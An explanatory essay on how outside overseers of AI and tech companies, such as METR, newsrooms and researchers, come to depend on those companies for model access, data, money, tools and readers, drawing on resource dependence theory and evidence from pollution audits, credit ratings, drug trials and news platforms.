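# How Overseers Come to Depend on the AI Companies They Scrutinize

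## What it means to depend on what you oversee

The outside bodies that examine AI companies often need things that only those companies can supply. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens". Companies bill for the use of their models by the token, a fragment of text, so free tokens are free use of the product. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and ordinary engineering. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, lists free model access among the "conflicting incentives" to which the organization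 is not immune.

An oversight institution, or overseer, is a body outside a company that examines the company's conduct and reports or acts on what it finds. Reporters get people inside a company to talk, check what they hear and publish it to a large audience, though they can't force anyone to answer. A reporter might find one teenager whose feed filled up with harmful videos, while academic and nonprofit researchers with the right data can estimate how many such teenagers there are. Independent evaluators such as METR work directly with the AI models. METR recently investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Regulators have legal powers that the others lack to demand documents, impose fines and sometimes keep a product off the market.

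An overseer depends on a company it scrutinizes if the company controls a resource that the overseer needs and cannot soon replace. A newspaper that could move its email from Google to another provider over a weekend, for example, does not depend on Google for email.

### Five resources

The resources that overseers most often need from technology companies are readers, data, model access, money and tools.

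Newsrooms are the main overseers that depend on other companies for readers. Many visits to a news site are referral traffic, which comes through links on other services, usually search engines or social networks. The company that runs the service can cut this traffic by changing its ranking formula, answering searchers' questions on its own page or dropping news altogether. The publisher often has no contract entitling it to the traffic.

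Researchers and regulators need data that platform companies hold, including the posts, view counts and advertising records that would show what a service does to people. Companies commonly share this data through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software request it. A company can close its API, charge for access, or rewrite the terms of use so that a given study breaks them.

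Anyone can pay to test a public AI model, as long as the company keeps the account open, but testing an unreleased model requires the company's cooperation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR work with their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the text that a model writes while it works through a problem. A company can end this access by declining to repeat the exercise. In 2024, the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledged that METR did not yet have formal arrangements that committed companies to provide such access.

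AI companies fund overseers through grants, licensing fees, research gifts or contracts. A company that wants to stop paying can usually let the funding run out instead of cancelling it. Some overseers refuse this money. METR, for example, does not accept donations even from individual employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

Tools are the software and computing that overseers use to do their work. Van Drunen, in *Safeguarding media freedom from infrastructural reliance on AI companies* (2025), gives the example of Google Pinpoint, which Google offers to journalists for finding patterns and quotations in their material. Newsrooms could in principle build such tools themselves, but AI is expensive to develop and a tool they build may be outdated soon after it is finished. A supplier can withdraw a tool by raising its price, changing its terms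 or retiring the product. Sjøvaag, Ferrer-Conill and Olsen, in *Capture Beyond the Platforms*, trace the reliance in Norway beyond software to subsea cables, internet exchange points and data centers.

### When a need becomes a dependence

The standard account of such relationships is resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) as a general explanation of why organizations behave as they do. According to the theory, understanding an organization requires looking at who controls the resources it needs, as well as at its leaders and stated goals.

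The core idea comes from a 1962 article by the sociologist Richard Emerson. Take two actors, A and B. A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about goals that B controls, and falls with how easily A can reach those goals some other way. Emerson then equates B's power over A with A's dependence on B:

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Power in this sense is always power over someone. When two sides depend on each other, each has power over the other, and the side that needs the other less has the advantage. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, illustrate mutual dependence with General Motors and Fisher Body: the carmaker could not easily get car bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher had no other buyer of that size. An AI company that wants a credible outsider to vouch for its safety work likewise depends on that outsider.

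Pfeffer and Salancik turned this into three factors. Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, explain them clearly.

The first factor in dependence is the importance of the resource, which has two parts. Magnitude is the resource's share of everything the organization takes in or puts out. Criticality is whether the organization could keep functioning without it. Nienhüser (2008) points out in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource may be a tiny part of an organization's costs and still be critical if its absence would stop the work. For example, a university may get a platform's dataset for free but be unable to do a study without it.

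The second factor is the supplier's discretion over who gets the resource. Every organization needs electricity, but as Jaquette notes, the electric company can't simply refuse to sell it. A regulator with a legal right to a company's documents is in a similar position to the electricity customer, but the company can refuse a researcher who can only ask for them.

The third is the lack of alternatives. The resource an overseer wants to examine is often the hardest to replace. METR, for example, uses free tokens both for everyday engineering and for studying the companies' models. If one company stopped supplying tokens for engineering, METR could buy them with donated money or use a competitor's model, which would be an inconvenience and an expense. But only Anthropic can supply Anthropic's unreleased model, and METR can't learn what that model does by testing a competitor's.

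High dependence requires all three factors together. Even then, Pfeffer and Salancik argue that an organization is vulnerable because its supply might change. In a passage that Jaquette quotes, they write that when supply is "stable and ample, there is no problem for the organization". An overseer should therefore worry less about a critical resource that arrives every month under a binding ten-year agreement than about a minor one that somebody at the company can cut off at any time.

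### How dependence differs from bribery and capture

An overseer can depend on an AI company without agreeing to do anything in return. An evaluator can accept free use of the company's models, report every serious problem it finds and still be in trouble if the free use stops. A bribe, by contrast, is payment for a particular act, such as signing an inspection certificate, and both sides know what the money is for.

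Regulatory capture is a broader idea than bribery. People usually trace it to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Stigler never used the phrase in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry wants things that only the state can give it, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products and control over prices. Stigler noted, for example, that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start up since the board's creation in 1938. In return, firms offer politicians campaign money, help turning out voters and jobs for party members.

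In Stigler's account, the company needs something from the state, whereas in METR's case the overseer wants something the company has, namely tokens. A single relationship can involve both kinds of need, but they call for different evidence and probably different remedies.

Capture also differs from dependence in that it requires intent. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, regulation that favors an industry is not capture unless the industry knowingly pushed for it. Dependence can do damage even when a company isn't trying to influence its overseers. A platform might close its API to save money or to sell the data to somebody else, and force a research group to shut down without anyone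 at the company having thought about that group.

The closest concept is infrastructural capture, which the journalism scholar Nechushtai introduced in 2018. An overseer is infrastructurally captured when it cannot operate sustainably without resources supplied by the organizations it oversees. This is the most extreme form of dependence. A newsroom that would lose a tenth of its readers if a search engine dropped it is partly dependent on the search engine, but it is captured only if it would close.

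The word "capture" is a little unfortunate, because it suggests that somebody did the capturing. Van Drunen objects to it for roughly this reason and prefers "infrastructural reliance", a term from the media scholar Simon. Talk of capture draws attention to companies that deliberately stifle critical stories, but Van Drunen thinks losing control over the values built into their tools is a more pressing problem for newsrooms. Google's Pinpoint, for example, necessarily highlights some patterns in a pile of documents over others, even if everyone at Google wishes the reporter well. The objection is a good one about motives, but it doesn't affect the condition in Nechushtai's definition, which is simply that the overseer couldn't carry on alone.

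### Three effects on scrutiny

Dependence could reduce scrutiny in at least three ways, which leave different traces.

A capacity effect occurs when scrutiny falls because the overseer has fewer resources, whether or not the company meant any harm. Suppose a search engine redesigns its results page and a newspaper loses a third of its visitors. Advertising income drops, and the paper lets go of the two reporters who covered technology. The paper then publishes fewer stories about technology, and probably fewer about the schools and the city council as well, even though nobody softened a story.

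A deterrent effect occurs when an overseer softens its scrutiny because it fears losing a resource over a critical finding. METR describes this kind of pressure unusually frankly in the *Frontier Risk Report*. It wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the design of the exercise, which let any company leave without public notice, and smaller decisions, such as how hard to contest redactions that companies requested. In some cases METR also withheld unflattering claims that it says were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. The withheld claims are hard to interpret, since a careful editor with no ties to the companies might have cut them too. The concessions on process are clearer evidence of a deterrent effect, because METR itself attributes them to its relationships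 with the companies.

A selection effect occurs when overseers acceptable to the company get resources and survive more often than others. Suppose two evaluators ask for early access to a model, and the company picks the one whose past reports caused it less trouble. Both evaluators are honest, and neither softens its reports out of fear, but the published record is still gentler than if the company had chosen at random. Selection can also work inside an organization. Nienhüser explains that Pfeffer and Salancik thought outside control operates largely through the choice of executives, because powerful parties favor leaders who resemble them and will protect their position. An overseer whose director was hired for being on good terms with the industry may never feel any pressure.

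The selection effect is the easiest of the three to miss. Interviews with current evaluators would not reveal it, because most of the people who could describe it are no longer evaluators.

### Why a vital resource may have no proven effect on findings

An overseer that could not survive without a company doesn't necessarily go easy on it, and resource dependence theory doesn't show that it will. Nienhüser, who judges the theory well confirmed overall, points out that Pfeffer and Salancik describe many ways an organization can respond to pressure, such as complying, dodging the demand, lining up other suppliers or trying to weaken the supplier's power over it. They never work out when an organization will choose each response. They do give a reason not to comply, which is that a supplier who gets its way once will expect to get it again.

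The theory's evidence also does not test whether a dependent organization tells the truth about its supplier. The 1978 book drew heavily on mergers and shared board members, and Davis and Cobb note that it measured them by industry rather than by firm, which can badly mislead. The book reported a pattern in how often competitors shared directors, a practice that US law has prohibited since 1914. Its industry categories were apparently so broad that makers of drugs, soap and paint counted as competitors.

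Claims of regulatory capture have similarly gone beyond the evidence. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted. They ask anyone claiming capture to provide a model of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, and to show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately in ways that could plausibly have caused much of the shift.

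A similar test for dependence would not require intent. It would require an estimate of what the overseer would have published if it didn't need the company, evidence that what it did publish was more favorable to the company, and some reason to attribute the difference to that need. The estimate is usually the hardest part to get. There is no record of the sentences an evaluator decided not to write, and there is rarely a second evaluator with the same access and no dependence to compare with the first. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases of capture, and a strict standard for dependence would also miss some real cases. Where nobody has made the comparison, the lack of a proven effect is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

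The same resource may both weaken and strengthen an overseer's findings. METR could not have tested internal models without access to them, and the public learns more from a report with some redactions conceded to the company than from no report. An evaluator that gave up such access to protect its independence could report much less about the company, even though it would have nothing to fear from it.

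## How dependence changes what overseers find and publish

An overseer with a critical finding about a company has to weigh the benefit of publishing it against the risk of losing support it needs from that company. Simple algebra helps separate how much the overseer needs that support from how likely the company is to withdraw it.

### A model of the decision to publish

Let V be the value to the overseer of publishing a critical finding, in dollars. V includes whatever the overseer cares about, such as protecting the public, so any exact figure is artificial. Publishing also raises the chance of losing some resource by p. If the overseer does lose the resource, the loss is

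L = B × s × (1 − r)

where B is the overseer's annual budget, s is the share of the budget that the resource supports, and r is the part of that support that the overseer could replace in time. An overseer is risk-neutral if it treats a 20% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $20 for certain. A risk-neutral overseer publishes if

V > pL

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $2 million. An AI company provides 30% of that, or $600,000, through free model use and a contract. The evaluator could replace $200,000 of this in time, so losing the company's support would cost it $400,000. If a critical report raises the chance of losing that support by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is $80,000. The evaluator therefore publishes only the findings it values at more than $80,000.

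This figure understates the pressure if the evaluator has only $300,000 in reserves. A $400,000 loss would force it to close, and its staff would also lose the work they hoped to do in later years. If they value that work at $3 million, a 20% chance of closing is an expected loss of $600,000, more than seven times the original figure. Another $100,000 in reserves would remove most of this pressure.

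The example treats p, the chance of losing support after publishing, as fixed, but companies presumably mind some findings more than others. Suppose publishing a minor finding is worth $100,000 to the evaluator and raises the chance of losing support by 20 points, while publishing a serious one is worth $300,000 and raises it by 80 points. If the support is worth $400,000, the expected losses are $80,000 and $320,000, so the evaluator publishes the minor finding and withholds the serious one.

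If the company would never retaliate, p is zero and the evaluator publishes anything with a positive value. Only the capacity effect remains. The company might still end its support for unrelated reasons, such as a bad quarter, leaving the evaluator with $400,000 less to spend on finding problems.

The selection effect can occur even if evaluators fear nothing and don't know what p is. Suppose ten evaluators publish everything they find, and five have strict standards for what counts as safe while five have lenient ones. Each year, companies renew their support for 90% of the lenient evaluators and 60% of the strict ones. After three years, about 73% of the lenient evaluators and 22% of the strict ones still have support. Lenient evaluators then make up more than three-quarters of those with support, up from half.

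Researchers have mostly studied these effects outside AI, in fields where someone could check the findings or compare them with those of a rival with a different funder.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to measure air and water pollution there three times a year. The regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports, and an audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years. These safeguards did little. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

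Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them in a treatment group, where they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
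- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, almost double what ordinary plants reported paying.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took measurements at some of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups.

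At ordinary plants, auditors reported 73% of their readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, in a narrow band just under the legal limit and 7% above the limit. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors at ordinary plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment cut these false reports by about 80%. Pollution at the treatment plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

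Some audit firms worked for both groups at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports from the two groups. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treatment plant than at an ordinary one, so the treatment didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms. When the researchers also subtracted the colleges' measurements from the auditors', the difference within firms was in the same direction but too noisy to rule out chance.

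The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treatment plant got all of them. Random assignment and a flat fee bring the model's p close to zero, since a plant can no longer fire its auditor or dock the fee. The repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus instead make auditors worse off if they file a false report. Some weaker evidence suggests that the bonus mattered by itself. When it began, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to ordinary plants, but the bonus started at the same time for the whole treatment group, so something else could have changed that year. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. With a central pool but no assigned auditors, for example, plants could still shop for a friendly one.

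Gujarat is an extreme case. Many of its auditors were apparently inventing numbers, and some charged too little to have taken the measurements. An AI evaluator that tests a model properly and then accepts a few redactions is doing something much milder, so we shouldn't expect an 80% improvement from changing who pays it.

### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Agencies used to charge investors for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it switched, its ratings rose to match. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that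 posed a greater conflict of interest, either because they were likely to bring in larger fees or because their credit quality was lower.

Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found something similar when they compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

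A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, though. An issuer under contract can show an agency confidential information, and after the switch, agencies that charged issuers got better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors. S&P's increases were concentrated among high-fee bonds, which looks like flattery, but the agency may also have worked harder on the accounts that paid it most.

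Charging investors for ratings creates a conflict too, because a client who already owns a bond probably wants it rated favorably. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that participants' ratings leaned toward the paying client's position, and leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. AI evaluators funded by donations face a similar problem. Their donors may have strong views about whether AI is dangerous, and an evaluator could lose a donor by publishing a reassuring report.

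Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and many people blame this on the fact that issuers paid the agencies. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, repeat the usual account, in which a bank that couldn't get an AAA rating from one agency went to another that would give it one. The theoretical paper *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* puts more of the blame on regulators, who had based banks' capital requirements partly on ratings. This gave buyers a reason to want a high rating even if it was wrong. If so, pressure from the people who use an overseer's findings can do as much damage as pressure from the company that pays for them.

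### Drug trials and the studies nobody sees

Medicine has many more studies of the link between funding and findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The result for harms was inconclusive because it came from only four papers and had a wide confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93).

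An inspector who checked only the methods of the sponsored studies would have missed the bias. Lundh and colleagues found that these studies did not differ from others in how they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. The clearest warning sign was that the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

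These comparisons don't show whether sponsorship changes findings or companies simply sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by examining psychiatric trials that compared exactly the same drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against its rival Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of those, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

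Most of this gap came from selective publication. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the gap shrank considerably, while differences in dose, length and the patients enrolled explained little of it. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes disappointing ones harder to hide. Other rules and habits were changing at the same time, so registration may not be the only cause.

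Companies also choose what to test. Oostrom found that they sponsor trials of more effective drugs and pick weaker drugs to compare them with. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, had suggested poorly chosen comparison drugs and publication bias as explanations for the same pattern. It included 13 studies that looked at methods, and none found company-funded research to be of poorer quality.

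Sponsors often run their own drug trials, so the closest parallel in AI is a company that tests its own model. But the results also apply to outside evaluators if the company can decide which questions they ask or which answers the public sees. The published record could then make the company look better than it should, even if every report is accurate.

### Advertisers and newspapers

Newspapers that depend on advertising have a conflict closer to the one in the model, because the advertiser doesn't write the story. In a survey Nyilasy and Reid published in 2011, 70% to 90% of US newspaper editors reported pressure from advertisers, but the overwhelming majority said they didn't give in to it.

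*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) examined how US newspapers covered car recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls are a good test because readers presumably want to know that their brakes might fail, while the manufacturer would prefer that newspapers not report it. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The paper also found suggestive evidence that lower coverage led to more deaths on the road.

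The bias was stronger for the more severe recalls. The model predicts this if advertisers care most about the worst news, so that p rises faster than V. An editor might hope for the opposite, that a newspaper would give in to advertisers only on small stories.

Beattie and colleagues found less bias where newspapers competed with each other for readers, and more where online platforms competed with them for advertising. Manufacturers didn't choose where to advertise at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. For example, Ford might advertise more in a town with many Ford buyers, and readers there might also dislike bad news about Ford.

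*Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) found that *Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney* were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that had advertised with them, even after the researchers accounted for the funds' expenses and past returns. It found little evidence of this bias in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. The funds that the magazines would probably have recommended without the advertising went on to earn returns similar to those of the funds they did recommend, so the bias may not have cost readers much.

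One possible explanation for the difference is that fund companies supplied a larger share of the magazines' advertising, which would make s larger. Another is that the newspapers had more to lose if readers stopped trusting them. The comparison covers only five publications and can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

AI evaluators face some of the conditions that caused trouble in these other fields. Frontier AI companies generally choose who evaluates them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that when the companies also pay, evaluators have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business, and they propose that companies pay into a common fund instead. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe a model risk losing access to it or facing legal threats.

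The companies have also tried to influence what evaluators publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. Two days after that report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its own risk assessments of the company. The worry about secrets may well be sincere, but a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

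Selective publication can distort AI results just as it distorted drug trials. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. If a company tested 27 equally good variants and published only the best score, luck alone would make that score about two standard deviations too high on average.

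There is much less evidence about whether dependence changes what AI evaluators write. Nobody appears to have run anything like the Gujarat experiment on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a simulation in which an evaluator is funded partly by fees from the companies whose models it tests. Its two pairs of runs with language models didn't match the effect on companies' shares hypothesized from simpler runs, but two pairs are too few to support much of a conclusion.

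The biggest difference from Gujarat is that nobody can easily check an AI evaluator's work. An engineering college can measure a factory's smoke again two weeks later and compare it with a legal limit. Repeating a test on an unreleased AI model requires the developer's permission, and there is no agreed limit for catastrophic risk. An evaluator can therefore soften a report without writing anything false, and perhaps without noticing, by describing a result as "concerning" instead of "dangerous" or by leaving out a test that seemed inconclusive.

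Some AI evaluators, such as METR, rely on AI companies for model access but not for funding. An accountant might put s close to zero for METR, but for an evaluator like this, s should measure the share of its work that relies on the company, and r will often be close to zero. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats revenue from a client as "material" when it could reasonably seem to threaten an auditor's independence, and suggests that an auditor could stay below that threshold more easily by also serving companies outside frontier AI. That would reduce financial dependence but wouldn't replace model access. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. If companies applied this to whole organizations instead of individuals, each evaluator would rely even more on a single company.

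Publishing can harm an evaluator even if the company withdraws nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies. An evaluator with shares in a company loses money if a damaging report lowers their price, even if p is zero. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Evaluators also face legal risk, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that legal protections can make them less likely to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

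### When reputation pushes the other way

So far the model leaves out what happens to an overseer that suppresses a finding and gets caught. Let q be the chance that the suppression comes out, and R the cost to the overseer in lost donors, staff and credibility. The overseer now publishes if

V + qR > pL

The invented evaluator from earlier faces an expected loss of $80,000 from publishing. If exposure of its silence would cost it $1 million and has a 10% chance of happening, staying silent has an expected cost of $100,000, so the evaluator publishes even if it sees no other value in doing so. If the chance of exposure is only 2%, the expected cost of silence falls to $20,000, and concern for reputation won't change many decisions.

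A company has a related reason not to punish honest critics. It gains little from a favorable report that nobody believes, and dropping an evaluator right after a harsh report makes later reports less credible. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* formalizes this argument for credit ratings. In its model, agencies' concern for their reputation keeps ratings sound regardless of who pays. The effect of competition on recall coverage is also consistent with this argument, since a newspaper that hides a recall risks losing readers to a rival that reports it.

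An overseer can profit from more than one kind of reputation. Duflo and colleagues write that auditors in Gujarat had an incentive to build "a reputation for leniency", because plants wanted to buy lenient audits. The regulator already thought the audits were useless and mostly gave them a cursory review, so an honest auditor had little to gain from impressing it. Even a valuable reputation for honesty may not last. Moody's employees testified after the financial crisis that once the agency went public, it pushed them toward revenue and market share, and they ignored problems.

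Whether AI evaluators earn more from a reputation for rigor or for leniency probably depends on why the company wants the evaluation. A company that volunteers for one wants credibility, so it needs an evaluator that skeptics trust, but a company that is legally required to get one may just want to pass. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Such a requirement stops companies from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but if they can still pick the auditor, it could also create demand for leniency, as in Gujarat.

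For reputation to discourage suppression, somebody must also be able to discover the suppressed finding. Much of an evaluator's evidence about an unreleased model is confidential, which keeps the chance of discovery (q) low. A serious incident might expose an omission later, or a departing employee might talk. A second evaluator could find the problem sooner. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, and criticizes the company for giving them less access than it had promised. Having several evaluators raises q only if their work overlaps. If one studies biological weapons and another studies sabotage by the model, neither is likely to notice what the other left out.

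## How news organizations depend on platforms for readers

A newspaper that publishes a critical story about Google may still need Google to send people to read it. Over roughly two decades, many readers went from starting at a newspaper's front page to following links from a Facebook feed or a Google results page. Either company can decide on its own to send newspapers more or fewer readers, and both have done so.

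### How a visit pays for reporting

Suppose someone searches Google for news about a school closure and clicks on a local paper's story. As the page loads, automated auctions sell the ad space on it, usually for a few dollars per thousand ads shown. The reader may open a second story, which shows more ads. A few readers come back often enough to hit the paywall and subscribe, and others sign up for a newsletter, which brings them back without a Google search.

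A hypothetical news site might get a million visits a month from search. If each visit shows six ads and advertisers pay $3 per thousand ads shown, the ads bring in $18,000 a month. If one visit in 5,000 leads to a $100 annual subscription, that adds $20,000. Search is worth $38,000 a month to this site, or $456,000 a year. Losing a third of that traffic would cost it about $150,000 a year, which might pay for two reporters in a small newsroom.

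Serving an extra visit costs a publisher almost nothing, so publishers had good reason to shape their work to attract more visits. *HuffPost* became known for a 2011 article that told people searching for the Super Bowl what time it started. Other newsrooms wrote headlines to get stories shared on Facebook, then hired video teams when Facebook favored video. These efforts took staff time away from other work, though the income from them may also have paid for reporting that few people searched for.

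Newsrooms are now adapting to AI in a similar way. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Axios tries out questions people might ask an AI system and tracks how often its journalism appears in the answers. Nobody seems to know what works. Ezra Eeman of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA said he had seen "countless playbooks" with contradictory advice.

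### Facebook's feed change and Canada's news block

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor posts from friends and family over posts from businesses and publishers. Mark Zuckerberg expected news to shrink from about 5% of the feed to about 4%. Some publishers lost far more than that implies. Will Oremus reported in *The Great Facebook Crash* (2018) that visits to *Slate* from Facebook fell 87%, from 28 million in January 2017 to less than 4 million in May 2018. The decline began a year before the announcement, so the 2018 change can't account for all of it. LittleThings, a lifestyle site that relied heavily on Facebook, closed within weeks of the change. Its chief executive said the new formula had wiped out about three-quarters of its unpaid traffic.

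Facebook has since changed its approach to news more than once. In January 2025 it began showing users more news and political posts, and its referrals to publishers rose 9% in the year to November 2025. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that these referrals were still 43% below their May 2023 level.

Canada provides a cleaner test because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed almost all news there. Parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023 to make the largest platforms pay news outlets whose work they carried. Google eventually agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta refused, and in August 2023 it began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for users in Canada.

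The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, measured the effect of Meta's news block a year later in *Old News, New Reality* (2024). Canadian outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Their engagement across all social media had fallen by 43%, so they had not made up most of the loss elsewhere. About 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting there. Only about a fifth of Canadians knew that Meta was blocking news. Engagement isn't the same as visits or income, so these figures don't show how many reporters lost their jobs because of the block.

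News sites have also lost visits when Google withdrew links or excerpts. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites studies that found losses after Google News closed in Spain and after Google stopped showing excerpts from German publishers that had withheld consent. Publishers had complained that these services profited from their work, but the services were evidently also sending them readers.

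### How an AI answer removes the click

A traditional search page lists links, and the reader usually has to open one to learn much. Google's AI Overviews, which launched in the United States in May 2024, put a generated answer above the links. Google draws the answer from pages in its search index and cites some of them. A reader who wants to know when the polls close can get the time without opening a link, and the newspaper that published it gets neither an ad view nor a chance to sell a subscription.

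Investigative reporting is harder to replace because a few sentences can't reproduce the documents and interviews behind a long story, though they can still convey its main finding. A critical story about an AI company could therefore reach more people than before while earning less for the newsroom that paid for it.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) measured how people respond to AI summaries in Google search results. Pew collected the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025, then in April reran their 68,879 distinct Google searches to see which ones produced a summary. About 18% did. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits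 to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The two kinds of click add up to 9% with a summary, which is 40% lower than the 15% without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Questions and long searches produced summaries more often, and people who ask a simple question may click less anyway. Google might also have shown users a different page in March from the one Pew collected in April.

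Randomized experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes one in which summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users who saw summaries did not report being more satisfied. Liu cites a second experiment and puts the loss of clicks in both at about 40%, so Pew's comparison was probably not far off.

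The effect on a whole site can be much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Google had introduced AI Overviews by default in the United States but not yet in the European countries where most readers of the German and French editions live. From May to December 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed summaries on only some searches, so these figures average over many visits that the feature couldn't have affected.

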